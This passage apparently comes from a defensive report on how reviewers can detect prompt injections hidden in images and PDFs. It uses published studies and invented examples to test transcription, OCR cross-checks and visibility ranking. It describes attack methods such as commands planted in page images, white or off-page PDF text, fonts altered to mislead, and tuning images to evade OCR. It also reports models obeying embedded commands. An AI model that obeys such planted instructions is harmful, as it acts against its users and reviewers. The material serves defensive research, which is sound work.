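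A plain transcript can omit features that influence a model, such as the colour of the text. Ide and colleagues asked models to score the overall sentiment of short sentences containing both positive and negative words, on a scale from −1 to +1. Colouring the positive words raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by as much as 0.42, and colouring the negative words lowered it by as much as 0.48. The wording stayed the same, so a reviewer who read only a plain transcript would not know that any words had been coloured.

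A transcript can also omit words that a reviewer could read in the image, such as the soft, shaded text that models missed in the full-size DecoyBench images. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that models failed to read altered Chinese and English words that people could still read. Reviewers should therefore see the image as well as the transcript.

### Asking the acting model what it read

Asking the acting model for the transcript has the advantage that its limits are the ones that matter, but the text may change what the model does when asked to copy it.

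In *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with images containing plainly visible instructions. One image contained an instruction to classify a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, while the user asked the model to output all the text in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B replied only "Negative". InternVL3.5-8B also classified the review instead of copying the text. After training on data that included similar conflicts, both models copied the text correctly. These were selected examples, and the benchmark's overall score combines such items with many others, so neither establishes how often models make this mistake.

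In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents, turned the pages into images and told three models to copy the passage containing the command without carrying it out. Depending on the type of command, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite succeeded 91% to 98% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 67% to 76%, and GPT-5-nano 37% to 54%.

Some of the failures may have been misreadings, refusals or omissions. However, GPT-5-nano copied neutral passages accurately, so poor reading alone is unlikely to explain its low score. The command clearly influenced Qwen when the model received the document as ordinary text. Qwen was told to copy a command that said to replace its answer with a fixed phrase, and it obeyed that command in 89 of 90 cases.

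All three models are small, and larger ones may copy text more reliably. But an attacker could also target the transcription step with an instruction to leave a passage out, much like the text in Goodside's white square.

Reviewers can't tell from an accurate transcript whether the model will obey the commands in it. Gemini copied 96% of the commands instructing it to replace its answer but followed none of them when answering questions about the page images. Qwen copied 76% and followed 77%. Still, a command in the extracted text is usually reason enough to reject the image, because someone put it there.

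A separate multimodal model can follow the same commands, so there is good reason to include an OCR program, which doesn't follow instructions, even though it reads text less accurately. If the OCR program finds a sentence that is missing from the acting model's transcript, the reviewer should look at that sentence closely.

The transcript should go to the reviewer, not back to the acting model as extra input. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen followed 41.8% of commands to add to or reformat its answer when they replaced its page images with OCR transcripts, compared with 1.1% when it received the images. They reported this comparison for only one model, but a company that adds OCR output to a prompt to improve accuracy could make attacks easier.

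### Too much harmless text

Extracted text is useful only if the reviewer reads it. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of half for the share of LAION-2B images that contain text. If uploads contain text at the same rate, a moderator who sees 1,500 images a shift would get about 750 lists of shop signs, captions, logos and T-shirt slogans. Reading them at 5 seconds each would take just over an hour.

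The moderator would waste most of that hour, because they would again be searching for a rare target, now in words instead of pictures. Busy screenshots and multi-page documents would be worse, since a single list of extracted text could run to hundreds of lines.

Software could leave out text it classifies as harmless, but a filter that looks for wording typical of commands would miss the hidden algebra problem in Howard's quiz or a false account number.

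### Putting hard-to-see text first

Software could instead rank the extracted text by how hard it is for a person to see. Text that a system can read but a person would hardly notice is suspicious regardless of its content, and it is the text reviewers most need help with. No published test of such a display with reviewers appears to exist, so the following one is an illustration.

The extractor returns each piece of text with its position in the image. Software then estimates the colour of the letters and of their immediate background, calculates the contrast ratio, and works out how tall the letters will be on the reviewer's screen. It puts a piece of text at the top if the ratio is below 1.5:1 or the capitals are less than 5 pixels tall. The rest goes into a folded list that the reviewer can open. For an invoice, the result might look like this:

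| Text found | Contrast ratio | Height of capitals on screen | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details in grey level 250 on white | 1.04:1 | 12 pixels | Yes |
| Conditions of sale in tiny black type | 21:1 | 3 pixels | Yes |
| "COPY" watermark in grey level 230 | 1.25:1 | 90 pixels | Yes |
| Company slogan in grey level 200 | 1.7:1 | 14 pixels | No |
| Items and prices in black | 21:1 | 12 pixels | No |

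The reviewer reads three entries instead of the whole invoice and can dismiss the watermark at a glance. The thresholds are guesses, so an organisation would have to set them by testing what its own reviewers can see on their screens.

The résumé study used similar criteria, but its detector worked from PDF text layers, which record the exact size and colour of each letter. In a photograph, software has to estimate both from the pixels, and the background may vary from one letter to the next.

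The contrast ratio can also be misleading, because it compares only luminance. Pure red letters on a mid-grey background (level 127) have a ratio of almost exactly 1:1, although most people can see them easily. The display would put them at the top, causing a false alarm. More seriously, the list would omit any text the extractor missed, and the display would put large black letters on a sign in the folded part, even if they spelled out an instruction.

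Software could rank text by its effect on the model to catch readable text that a reviewer might overlook. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes an automated defence built on a related idea. The acting model picks out the text that seems likely to affect its answer, and software makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. If the model gives the same valid answer to both copies, the system uses that answer. The defence corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by misleading text and spoiled 0.5% to 1.1% of the correct answers.

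A review tool could use such replacements to find text that changes an agent's proposed action and show reviewers that text first. Lu and colleagues didn't test this with people, and their attack texts were misleading words, not commands. The method couldn't distinguish a false account number from a genuine one, since either would change the payment.

### Evidence from computer-aided detection

Radiologists have worked for decades with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on scans. A list of extracted text is a similar aid, and the experience with scans suggests that reviewers may search less carefully for anything the list leaves out, which is a form of automation bias.

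*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 mammogram readers who judged 60 cases with the software's marks and 19 others who judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen many that the software had handled wrongly. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers who had its marks correctly recalled the woman for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without them. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups of readers.

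Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) found a likely reason in an eye-tracking study, *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* They had 47 untrained volunteers look for targets in noisy images. For some participants, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the experiment where the marks indicated possible locations, the marks improved overall performance, but participants missed more of the unmarked targets than without them. People with the marks also looked at less of the image.

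*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 323,973 women in the United States and found no benefit from the older aids in ordinary clinics. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the aid and 87.3% without it, and the aid didn't reduce false alarms.

Newer software has done better. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the results in 2025 in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial (MASAI)*. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group, with nearly the same false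 positive rates (1.5% and 1.4%). Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The software both marked suspicious areas and selected which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the marks.

An aid can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes people less careful, provided that it finds enough. Suppose reviewers catch 46% of injected texts without a list. With one, they catch 90% of the texts on it and 21% of the others. (The 46% and 21% come from Alberdi and colleagues' unmarked cancers, and the 90% is invented.) If the list includes a share *p* of the injected texts, the overall hit rate is:

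0.90*p* + 0.21(1 − *p*)

If the list included 80% of the injected texts, reviewers would catch about 76%, compared with 46% without the list. The list would help only if it included more than about 36% of them. Where a tumour grows doesn't depend on what the software misses, but attackers can test their images against common OCR programs and use the ones whose text is missed. If every injected text evaded the software this way, the list would include none of them and reviewers would catch 21%.

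As a precaution, reviewers could inspect the image and record a decision before seeing the list of extracted text, so that they search without relying on it. This takes longer, and they might rush the first look if they know the list is coming.

### Comparing a PDF's text layer with the page

When a PDF has a text layer, software can extract it, render the page as an image, run OCR on that image and compare the two sets of words. Each type of mismatch has different possible causes. A photograph has no text layer, so it can't be checked this way.

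| Where the words appear | What an attacker may have done | Common harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the text layer | Hidden the text from view | OCR missed visible text; leftover watermark |
| Only on the page | Put an instruction inside a picture | Scans, stamps, logos, charts |
| In both, but with different wording | Changed how the font displays stored characters | OCR misread some letters |

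Words that appear only in the text layer are dangerous if the system gives that layer to the model. White lettering is the best-known way to hide them, but *PhantomLint* (2025), which introduces a detector for hidden prompts, describes several others. Text can sit in a layer that is switched off, behind an image, or outside the part of the page that a viewer displays. In one test, ChatGPT could still read text outside the page's boundaries.

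Words that appear only on the page are dangerous if the model receives page images. Almost any letterhead or chart contains such words, so a reviewer would need the visibility ranking or another way to narrow them down.

In the third type, a font draws one character while the file stores another, so the reviewer might see an ordinary sentence where the text layer contains an instruction. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a set of test documents for detectors of hidden prompts, cites research on fonts that attackers alter for this purpose. A reviewer could find the difference by searching or copying the text, but not by reading the page.

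OCR mistakes complicate the comparison. If OCR gets 1% of words wrong, a 500-word page produces about five mismatches and a thousand-page court file about 5,000. Software can reduce these by reporting only runs of, say, five or more unmatched words. This would still catch most hidden sentences but miss a false account number or a single extra skill in a résumé.

A match between the two versions doesn't prove that a person can see the words. If the OCR program can read near-white text on the rendered page, the same words will appear in both versions and the software will report nothing. This will happen more often with OCR that is better at reading faint text. The comparison therefore needs a separate visibility check, using the colours and sizes stored in the PDF or the contrast measured on the rendered page.
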